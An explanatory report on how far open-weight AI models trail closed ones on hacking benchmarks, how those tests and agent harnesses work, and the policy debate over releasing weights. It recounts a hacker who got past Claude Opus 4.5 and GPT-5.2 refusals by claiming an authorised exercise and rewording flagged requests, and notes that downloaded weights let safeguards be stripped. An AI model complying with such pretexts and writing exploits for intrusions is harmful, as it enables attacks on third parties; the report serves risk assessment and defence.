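# Open-weight and closed AI models on cybersecurity benchmarks: how large the gap is and what it means for misuse

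## Open-weight models and how hacking skill is tested

Open-weight language models are AI systems that their developers publish for anyone to download, alter and run. The strongest models so far have been closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model on its own or its partners' servers and sells access. Some models of both kinds can now find flaws in other people's software and use them to break in. Governments and research groups therefore measure how well each model hacks, and how many months open-weight models take to match the level a closed model reached earlier. Most of these measurements date from 2026. Understanding the results requires knowing what people can do with a downloaded model, how a software flaw leads to an attack, and how the tests work.

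### What a download contains

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, which developers call weights or parameters. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, describes them as billions of values that the model learned in training and that effectively make it up. The largest models now have trillions. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model takes many data-centre chips, so only people who can buy or rent those machines can use the weights themselves.

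Renting servers to run an open-weight model is not hard. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, downloaded the Chinese model's weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on their own cloud servers. Because they did not use Z.ai's service, the company could not see what they typed.

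A customer of a closed model gets much less. They can only send and receive text, and the developer can read the traffic, filter it, ban the account or withdraw the model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of trusted partners. A developer can restrict access in this way only while nobody outside the company has the weights.

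The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's counterpart to CAISI, lists several benefits of holding a model's weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). A downloader can keep all data in-house, adapt the model to a particular job and pay only for computing, and no provider can change or retire a model that a business depends on. Certain kinds of safety research also need the weights. But the downloader can also remove any refusals the developer trained in, and nobody monitors how the model is used on a private server.

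Nor can the developer take any of this back. It can delete its own download page, but not the copies on other people's disks, and each copy is as good as the original. A licence does not change that. Moonshot attached restrictive terms to Kimi K3, which may bind a company with lawyers but will hardly trouble a criminal. (For the same reason "open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source": developers often publish the weights and keep the rest. *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max* gives the training data and methods of that earlier Moonshot model as undisclosed.)

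### The life of a flaw

Suppose a free software library reads image files, and a few thousand other programs include it, such as photo apps, chat services and a hospital's scanning system. Every image starts with a header that gives the picture's width. The library sets aside memory for that width, then copies in the image data without checking that it fits. Ordinary images cause no trouble, but if a header gives a width of ten pixels and ten thousand pixels of data follow, the surplus overwrites memory that the program uses for something else. The missing check is a vulnerability, and it may stay in the code for years.

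Someone then finds the flaw, perhaps by reading the code closely or by running a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and waits for a crash. Fuzzing is inexpensive but slow. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a median of 324 days for automated tools to expose flaws in the open-source projects that Google fuzzes continuously. The finder now has a proof of concept, an image that makes the program crash. An exploit takes more work. The finder has to arrange the surplus bytes so that the program runs instructions of the finder's choosing. Opening the picture is then enough to lose control of the machine. As long as the library's maintainers don't know about the flaw, it has no fix and is called a zero-day.

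If the finder is honest and reports the flaw, the maintainers write a patch, two lines that compare the data with the stated width, and publish it in the library's source code. The flaw gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Users of the photo app aren't protected until its makers take up the new version, test it and ship an update, and the users install it. This delay is called the patch gap, and it is risky because the two new lines show any attentive reader where the old code fails. Security researchers call a flaw at this stage a one-day. Attackers have worked backwards from patches for decades, and models can now do it too. The research group Epoch AI reports on its page *Open-weight models* that the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

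Honest researchers and thieves do the same work until the researchers report the flaw to the software's maintainers. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested found 34 zero-days, which the team disclosed to the projects' maintainers, and 18 old patches that had not fully fixed the flaw. Any of these findings would have been just as useful to an attacker. Maintainers need the same skill, since they have to reproduce a crash before they can be sure they have fixed it. Human experts take about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

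Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *BountyBench* by having AI agents try to detect, exploit and patch 40 flaws for which software projects had paid rewards. OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% and exploited 32.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. The researchers' own agents were about equally good at both tasks, exploiting 40–67.5% and patching 45–60%, so the two commercial products' better results on patching may be partly due to their design. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a real breach.

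Once a fix exists, defenders still have to install it on every machine, because an attacker needs only one machine without it.

### How a model comes to act

A language model only produces text, so to break into anything it needs a harness, which is software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the results, and keeps some memory of what has happened so far. In *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the model starts each step by reading this memory and writing a response that includes an action, such as a command to list files. The harness executes the action on a Linux machine stocked with security tools, then adds the response and the output to the memory. This repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of steps.

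Small design choices in this software matter a good deal. The Cybench agent kept only its opening instructions and the last three rounds in memory, so a password found in round two could be gone by round six unless the model had written it down again. When the researchers gave their agent web search or a fuller terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better and GPT-4o did worse.

The effect can be large. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, on 200 puzzles from student hacking competitions. With a plain harness, it solved 30.4% in one attempt and 39.6% in sixteen. When the harness could diagnose each failure and rewrite its own instructions, tools and notes before the next attempt, the model solved 54.7% in the same number of attempts, with no change to its weights.

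If the model had a 30.4% chance of solving each puzzle on every try, it would solve 99.7% of them within sixteen tries (1 − 0.696¹⁶). Its score actually rose by only nine percentage points, because it could solve some puzzles fairly reliably and could hardly solve the others at all, even with repeated tries. Evaluators write "pass@1" for the success rate on one attempt and "pass@*k*" for the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. A pass@1 score from one laboratory is not directly comparable with a pass@16 score from another.

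Scores also depend on the token budget, which limits how many tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) a model may read and write before the evaluators stop it. AISI allowed five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each on its short tasks and 100 million tokens per run on its long simulated attacks. A 100-million-token run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. A published score therefore reflects the model, the harness, the number of attempts and the token budget, though headlines usually attribute it to the model alone.

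### Puzzles, known flaws, simulated networks

Most of the tests fall into three families, which differ in how much of a real attack they contain.

In a capture-the-flag competition (CTF), a contestant breaks into a prepared system and retrieves a hidden string, the flag. Cybench consists of 40 such challenges from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024, in six categories including cryptography and web security. In one challenge, a login page asks for a one-time password. The source files reveal the username and the ordinary password, and a faulty comparison in the code lets an intruder skip the one-time check. A model scores 1 for the right flag and 0 for anything else, although the researchers also split each task into subtasks for partial credit. They measured difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, which ranged from 2 minutes to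 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024, no model working without hints solved a challenge that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes.

CTFs are cheap to run and easy to mark, but each one usually tests a single skill in a self-contained setting. Contestants also know that a way in exists, a big advantage that real attackers can't count on. AISI's own short tasks, graded from "technical non-expert" to "expert", are tests of this kind too.

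Other tests use flaws that people once found in real software. For Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, these were 40 web-application flaws published within six weeks of 2024, all of them "critical" on the standard severity scale. The researchers rebuilt each vulnerable website in an isolated environment and wrote a working exploit for it, at a cost of 5 to 24 person-hours per flaw. The agent then has to achieve any one of eight things:

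- knock the site offline
- read files on the server
- create a file there
- read a secret database table
- change the database
- log in as administrator
- raise the privileges of an ordinary account
- make the server send a request to a forbidden address

A grading program next to the website checks for each of these, for example by testing whether a table's contents have changed. In the "zero-day" setting the agent gets only the site and the goals; in the "one-day" setting it also gets the public description of the flaw. At launch, the agent from Cybench scored 2.5% in the one-day setting with five attempts, while a team of agents with a standard tool for attacking databases scored 13%.

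CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects. The agent usually gets the unpatched source code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The evaluators compile the program with sanitizers, which are checks that force a crash when the program misuses memory, and run the agent's input on the versions from before and after the patch. The input must crash only the unpatched version. If the patched version crashes too, the agent has probably hit some other bug. There are four levels of difficulty. At level 0 the agent must find a flaw without a description. Level 1 is the normal test, level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and level 3 adds the patch, which imitates the situation of an attacker working in the patch gap.

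A high CyberGym score does not by itself show that a model can carry out an attack. At the normal level, the agent is told what the flaw is and roughly where to find it, and it only has to cause a crash, which is not the same as taking control of the machine. The flaws are also all memory errors, nearly all of them in C and C++ programs. Newer benchmarks fill some of these gaps. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests discovery, proof of concept and patching together on 920 flaws, and ExploitBench scores how far a model gets from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine towards full control.

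Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out an attack with many steps, which puzzles and single flaws don't show. They are simulated networks in which the model has to move from machine to machine through a sequence of steps; one of AISI's has 32. Ranges come closest to a real intrusion, but they still leave out a great deal. In July 2026 AISI's ranges had no defenders who fought back, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model began with a foothold inside the network. There are also few ranges, so AISI treats comparisons from them as weaker evidence than those from its 70 short tasks. When a model stalls halfway, the record of the run isn't enough to tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a very long job.

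### Tests that models have outgrown

Cybench is finished as a measure of the best models. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of it in 2024, according to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026). By April 2026, as *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, has it, Opus 4.5 stood at 89% and both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview at 100%, on the 35 challenges that Anthropic could run. (AI World credits Opus 4.6 with its near-perfect score only over thirty attempts. For Mythos Preview one was enough.)

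OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex reached 90% on version 1.0 of CVE-Bench in February 2026. On version 2.1, Fan and colleagues got 26.1% from Kimi-K2.5 at a single attempt in the one-day setting and 18.3% in the zero-day setting. These results don't measure the gap between closed and open models, because the benchmark version and the harness differ as well as the model. CAISI now lists both Cybench and CVE-Bench under "historical benchmarks".

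Models can still improve a little on CyberGym. When it launched in 2025, the best combinations of model and agent scored around 20%, and GPT-5's score rose from 7.7% to 22.0% when it was allowed to reason at length before acting. Anthropic's April 2026 figures are 51% for Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. The highest achievable score may be a few points below 100%, because a human check of 300 tasks found that about 4% of the descriptions lacked enough information despite passing the quality filter. Anthropic reported five cyber evaluations for Claude Opus 5, a later model, but did not include Cybench or CyberGym.

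A saturated benchmark, on which the leading model scores 100%, cannot show how far ahead that model is. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes how people missed a large difference in exploit development between two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, because they compared them on benchmarks where both scored near the maximum. An open-weight model that scores as high on such benchmarks will also look equal to the leader.

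### The models that recur

The lag between an open and a closed model is the difference between their release dates. Most of the dates below come from AISI and CAISI. AISI places DeepSeek V4-Pro five months after Opus 4.5, which puts its release in April. The exact day for Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, comes from Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*. Moonshot tends to offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later. It did this with Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, and with Kimi K3.1 Pro, for which AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives both dates. Counting from the release of the weights makes the lag a few weeks longer. The last two rows represent the closed frontier at the end of 2026. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on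 ExploitGym* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves the first users of GPT-6 Cyber individually.

| Model | Developer | Access | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | closed | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | closed | February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | closed, selected partners | 7 April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | closed | April 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | open-weight | April 2026 |
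| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | closed, selected partners | June 2026 (Fable 5: 9 June) |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | open-weight | 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | open-weight | mid-July 2026, weights around the end of July |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | open-weight | August 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | open-weight | October 2026, weights in November |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | closed, by approval | November 2026 |
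| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | closed | November 2026 |

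## Four views of what the narrowing gap means

People who have read the same test results disagree about what they mean. Anthropic thinks that publishing a model with strong hacking skills does irreparable damage. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects the software industry to get through a costly and unpleasant period. The US Commerce Department doubts that the Chinese models have caught up. Tom Uren, who writes about security policy, thinks criminals will get these abilities whatever anyone does, so the remaining job is to fix software.

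Most of the people and organisations in this dispute have something to sell or a policy to defend. That is a reason to carefully check the premises that suit each of them, though it doesn't make any of them wrong.

### A release that nobody can undo

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected partners, through its Project Glasswing programme. The company expected other developers to reach the same level before long, and it wanted the people who defend important software to find the flaws first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in September, reports that those partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. By then Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which anyone could download. The Anthropic team judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete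 exploits on its own.

Anthropic's objection to releases of this kind comes down to three premises:

1. A model that builds exploits by itself makes it much easier for malicious people to launch damaging attacks.
2. The controls that keep a closed model from criminals fail once someone has the weights.
3. Nobody can take the weights back.

The release therefore permanently increases what every attacker can do, and the developer cannot reverse the decision if it turns out badly.

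Organizations that don't sell models accept the second and third premises. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist manipulative prompts. AISI also stresses that release is irreversible, though it gives considerable weight to the benefits of openness. Security researchers were already worried about the first premise in June, when the weaker GLM-5.2 came out. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported their concern that automated hacking was becoming much cheaper and easier to obtain.

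Closed models aren't safe. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat all kinds of refusals, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Anthropic's argument doesn't depend on closed models being safe, because xAI and Google can patch their models once they learn of the problem, while Z.ai can only patch its next model.

The danger from a permanent release can still shrink over time. A copy of GLM-5.3 will find the same flaws in 2030 that it finds today, but by then most of them will be exploitable only on machines whose owners never installed the fixes. Project Glasswing rests on the same reasoning, since a head start is useful only if defenders can fix a large share of the flaws an attacker's model would find. How long the danger lasts depends on how quickly people patch, and browsers are patched much faster than hospital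 scanners.

Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then published them under a permissive licence. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of building exploits, and the requirement has no end date. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art.

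Both companies earn their money from closed models, and a free model of similar ability takes customers from them. *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI* (Hsiao, 2026) cites a report that both were lobbying for tighter controls in July. The strength of the argument about irreversibility doesn't depend on who makes it, but commercial interest could more easily bias the first premise, which relies on an estimate of how much harm a given model adds.

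### A danger the industry can live through

Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects and has trained open models himself, so restrictions would affect his own field. He was sceptical of the alarm from the start, but less so than the headline of his April article, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, suggested. In the article, he granted that this case was harder than earlier scares over open models, because the harms feared from GPT-4, especially biological ones, were rather hypothetical, whereas computer systems were plainly open to attack. He also thought that much of the difficulty came from ignorance of what Mythos could do and of the state of the systems it would attack.

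By autumn Lambert thought he had some evidence. In a post that Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, dates to 6 October, he argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos frightening, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that little had visibly changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought the leak would have led to more break-ins and been bad for society, but he expected existing trouble to accelerate, without a sudden jump. He added that people warning of disaster had in effect made a falsifiable prediction and were set up to be wrong. Blanco reports that the post also said public information tied most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models, and that Lambert admitted he had much to learn about security and that a real answer would take years.

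A month is a short time to judge by. Blanco objects that an attack can happen without anyone tracing it to a particular model, so a lack of public cases proves little. The comparison is also uneven, because GLM-5.3 arrived in August, after Anthropic's partners had spent about four months looking for flaws with Mythos Preview. An accidental release in April would not have given them that time. If the period after GLM-5.3 was calm, the restriction that Lambert thought unnecessary may be part of the reason.

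A series of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in late October, and some people called it "Black October". In the 25 October podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) and his co-host Florian Brand included on their agenda the question of whether they had been wrong. Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reprinted the disputed passage and reexamined it.

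He conceded less than one might expect from the title. He still largely stood by what he had written, though he said "I'm nervous about it" and repeated that he was no security expert. The distinction that mattered to him was between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure actually going down, and he thought events had not gone beyond the first. He gave the example of an exploit that Epoch AI had built with GLM-5.3, which could steal files from a Firefox user who merely visited a website. Besides finding the flaw, an attacker would still have to set up that website and bring victims to it.

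He withdrew the word "fine", or at least his use of it without a definition. He now described the likely future as a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. "Fine" might still suit someone who already expected hard times from AI, but it gave anyone else too mild a picture of what was coming. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had spoken soberly of a new period of instability.

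Some critics had told Lambert that nobody serious ever predicted a true disaster. He answered by quoting the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in criminal hands "would be an actual disaster", and Anthropic, which had written that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe". He also argued that what counts is how the public and the federal government hear such warnings. That may be true, but it weakens his own test, because a prediction that exists mostly in the listener's impression is very hard to falsify. Wiblin's sentence can turn out false, but "could be severe" is compatible with nearly anything.

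Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reaches a similar conclusion by asking which dangers require action before any harm appears. A superintelligent AI planning to take over would hide its intentions until it was ready, so waiting for evidence would be foolish. Criminals who used open models to hack people would soon be noticed, because they would do billions of dollars in visible damage. Anthropic's side could reply that a government that waits for such damage can restrict the next model but not the one that caused it.

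The other half of this view concerns defenders, and Saxe (2026) sets out the reasoning most fully in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He argues that defenders greatly outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They control the software under attack and can have a model check it before they release it. They also have more to gain, because a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it likes by traditional means, while defenders are losing and have a strong incentive to adopt new tools fast. Saxe also points out that attackers have had AI help with social engineering (tricking people into giving access) for several years without completely changing how they work. He concludes that closed companies should offer their best hacking models widely, with monitoring, and that American laboratories should publish more weights.

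The premise about skilled teams seems right, but relying on it is the argument's main weakness, because people who couldn't break into anything before may gain the most.

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* adds that without open models, a few rich organisations would hold the strongest defensive tools. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing such models, so it has an interest in this argument, but it has also needed an open model itself. It used one to analyse a July hack by OpenAI agents because questions about the incident set off closed models' security filters, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, another critic in The Next Web's article, calls that overstated. Fasano and colleagues concede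 that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too, so the disagreement is over how much it helps and whether the help comes before the harm.

The best-known advocate of open models is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. He backed open weights in his first post on X in July, while Washington was debating how to respond to Moonshot's release of Kimi K3. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter supporting open weights, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026), Huang argues that restricting open models could weaken cybersecurity and would concentrate power among a few closed providers. He wants the United States to develop more open models of its own.

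Huang and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favors a more cautious approach, are partly arguing about different things, though journalists have cast this as a fight between them. Anthropic warns about what a criminal can do with a downloaded model. Huang and his allies worry at least as much about who will own the technology, which hacking benchmarks don't measure. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, also considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for openness, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Huang has a commercial interest too, because Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and if models cost less, more of the money spent on AI can go to hardware.

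### A lead that the headlines hide

The US Commerce Department disputes the assumption, shared by both camps so far, that open models have come close to the closed frontier. It interpreted its own evaluators' results on Kimi K3 as a sign that closed American models remained well ahead and that talk of parity was mistaken.

This view is plausible because developers announce new models with the benchmarks on which they do well, and many of those benchmarks are saturated. The strongest American models are also available only to approved customers, or to nobody outside the company, so comparisons with models on public sale leave out part of the lead. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, says in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data that a frontier model needs, which is a reason to expect the lead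 to last.

Lambert and Brand saw a similar pattern outside cybersecurity in October. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely read index that combines many tests. But further down in Moonshot's own announcement, it trailed GPT-6 Astra by about 20 points on a test of scientific work at the command line. Users' impressions were also mixed. In the first week, the index, which is made up of familiar tests, seemed to have overstated the model's ability.

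The case has two weak points. First, "well ahead" can mean a large difference in scores on a given day or a long time before open models catch up, and in a fast-moving field a model may lead by a wide margin for only a few months. Second, AISI later found that Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5.

The other difficulty is that the American lead has limited relevance to misuse. If a certain level of skill was dangerous enough in April for Anthropic to restrict it, a downloadable model at that level is equally dangerous even when American companies have something better in reserve. The lead matters for safety only to the extent that defenders get to use the better model in time. It matters much more for judging who is winning a technological race, which is a natural concern for a commerce department. The department promotes American industry and enforces the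 export controls that keep advanced chips from China, and a durable lead reflects well on both efforts.

### Too late to restrict access

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published by the national-security site Lawfare on 26 June, Uren (2026) bases much of his argument on the case of one hacker, a young man in Addis Ababa. The security firm OALABS Research obtained his working files from a compromised computer that he used to launch attacks. He was careless enough to edit his CV on the same machine, yet he had broken into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

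His prompts were often vague. The models looked up exposed services, identified likely flaws, wrote the exploit code and collected the data. He told them he was doing an authorised security exercise. In more than a thousand sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request more mildly, stressed that he was authorised and got what he wanted.

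Uren takes this to show that a model cannot distinguish a thief from a hired tester, because both type the same things and differ only in intent. In his view, stricter safeguards on closed models would not achieve much, and neither would keeping the newest models from the public. Neither of the models the hacker used was at the frontier by June, and Uren thinks the hacker could easily have done the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that people can run on their own hardware. He calls stopping bad actors from getting dangerous models "an unwinnable battle" and concludes that governments should prepare for a time when everyone has a model of Mythos 5's level on a desktop computer. He thinks they should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing public and private systems.

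The step from Opus and GPT to Qwen is Uren's judgement, and OALABS did not test it. It also seems to conflict with another passage of the same article, which says that open models can't yet run a fully automated campaign and that they speed up the work of experts, because the man in Addis Ababa was not an expert. Someone on Anthropic's side could add that all his sessions passed through the servers of two companies that might, with better monitoring, have caught him, and that nobody would have been in a position to catch him if he had used Qwen. The largest open models also still need data-centre chips. However, Uren was writing before either GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 existed, and both releases went the way he expected.

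The case is also a problem for Saxe, who assumes that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for them and block them. This attacker relied only on closed models, and Lambert's October claim about known attacks suggests that he was not unusual.

Uren wrote in response to a call to action from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats" and urged organisations to prepare. Uren infers that the agencies no longer believe anyone can confine these abilities to well-meaning users. That may be right, but the agencies' job is to get organisations to protect themselves, and they would presumably give the same advice if they agreed with Anthropic or Lambert.

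Others object to restriction for reasons beyond futility. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the present approach excessive and likely to harm security in the long run, although the think tank allows that keeping malicious people out may remain part of the answer. Restriction also leaves other ways to find the same flaws. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find, without such a model, many of the bugs that Mythos was finding, and the security firm Aisle said that the agents it sells had beaten Mythos in several tests. Uren's newsletter has a smaller commercial tie, because it runs sponsored interviews and that week's was about a project by OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits to secure open-source software.

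### Where the views part

Some of this is a quarrel about values, such as how much power a handful of companies should hold. Much of the rest turns on facts:

1. How many months do open-weight models trail the closed frontier, and is the lag shrinking? The Commerce Department needs a substantial lead. Uren needs one too short to be worth defending.
2. Can open models find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits? Anthropic's alarm is mainly about this ability.
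3. Can they carry an attack through a whole network without an expert to guide them? If not, Lambert's remark that an exploit is only one step keeps much of its force.
4. How far can anyone trust the measurements, given worn-out benchmarks, different harnesses and evaluators who may not bring out a model's best?
5. Do any safeguards survive the publication of the weights, and how much better do those on closed models hold up against someone like the OALABS hacker?
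6. Have real attacks increased as scores have risen, and did open models contribute? Lambert has staked his forecast on the answer.
7. How much time do defenders have before attackers hold an equally capable model, and can they fix enough in that time? Project Glasswing makes sense only if they can, and so does Saxe's optimism.
8. Which measures by governments and developers would still make a difference once the weights are public, and which would have to come before?

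## How many months behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI each published tests of GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model for hacking. AISI reported that the gap to closed models had narrowed, while CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was still "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Both found GLM-5.2 about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, but they measured the gap differently. AISI counted the months since Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, and CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with the best models that American companies had released since.

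### Months and points

The lag compares release dates, while the score gap is the difference in score between the open-weight model and the best closed model on the same day. People call both "the gap", but one can grow while the other shrinks.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the lag was a little over four months. But by June, Opus 4.6 was no longer the leading model. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had come out in April, and AISI counts them among the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. On CTF-Archive, CAISI's collection of capture-the-flag puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% and GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%, so a model that is four months behind can still solve little more than half as many puzzles as the leader.

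The April jump did not change GLM-5.2's lag, which is measured from Opus 4.6's release date. If open models needed a year to make the same jump, the delay would appear only in the lag of later releases. AISI likewise warned in July that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat what Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had done.

The same problem arose with Kimi K3 a few weeks later. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model above GLM-5.2 but significantly below the newest closed models, both at building exploits and at attacking a simulated network. It did not give the gap in months. The Commerce Department based its case on this result, but the result couldn't settle the matter, because open models following at a steady distance of a few months would also show a large score gap shortly after a jump by closed models.

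Neither measure shows how long an attacker has to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of withholding open weights, separates the lag between release dates from the time a particular person needs to find an adequate substitute by any route. Someone who can talk a closed model into helping, as the hacker in Addis Ababa did, doesn't have to wait for the open one. The paper treats the time until anyone deploys an attack or a defence as a third quantity, and lists several of these times as unmeasured.

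### Seventy short tasks

AISI's July estimate relies mainly on 70 short tasks, taken from a suite of 96 because older models had also attempted them. They cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacks on websites, and cryptography. AISI grades them by the experience a person would typically need:

| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
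|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | about 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

AISI compared average success rates over five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. In AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

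GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, so its similar average does not come from solving nearly all the easy tasks and failing the hard ones. The comparison at the expert level is rough, however, because there are only eight expert tasks. Solving one of them every time rather than never raises a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed ones, so it is less likely that the smaller token budget in the first comparison hid a difference. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. If so, the true lag on these tasks was a little shorter than four or five months. The upper end of AISI's published range, seven months, comes from its simulated networks, where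 GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5.

The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later and was roughly as skilled, cost $0.28. These are estimates based on the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ, but probably not by enough to erase the forty-fold difference between DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5.

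### Putting different tests on one scale

CAISI reached the same answer, Opus 4.6, with different tasks, a different harness and a different budget. It combined several tests using item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational testing to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same results.

CAISI gives each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

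p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. A more capable model is more likely to succeed on every task. A computer searches for the capabilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fit the recorded successes and failures.

For its charts, CAISI rescales the scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, as in chess ratings. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance of success means odds of 4. If two models are *d* points apart, the ratio of their odds on any given task is 10^(d/400), so a 120-point lead roughly doubles the odds.

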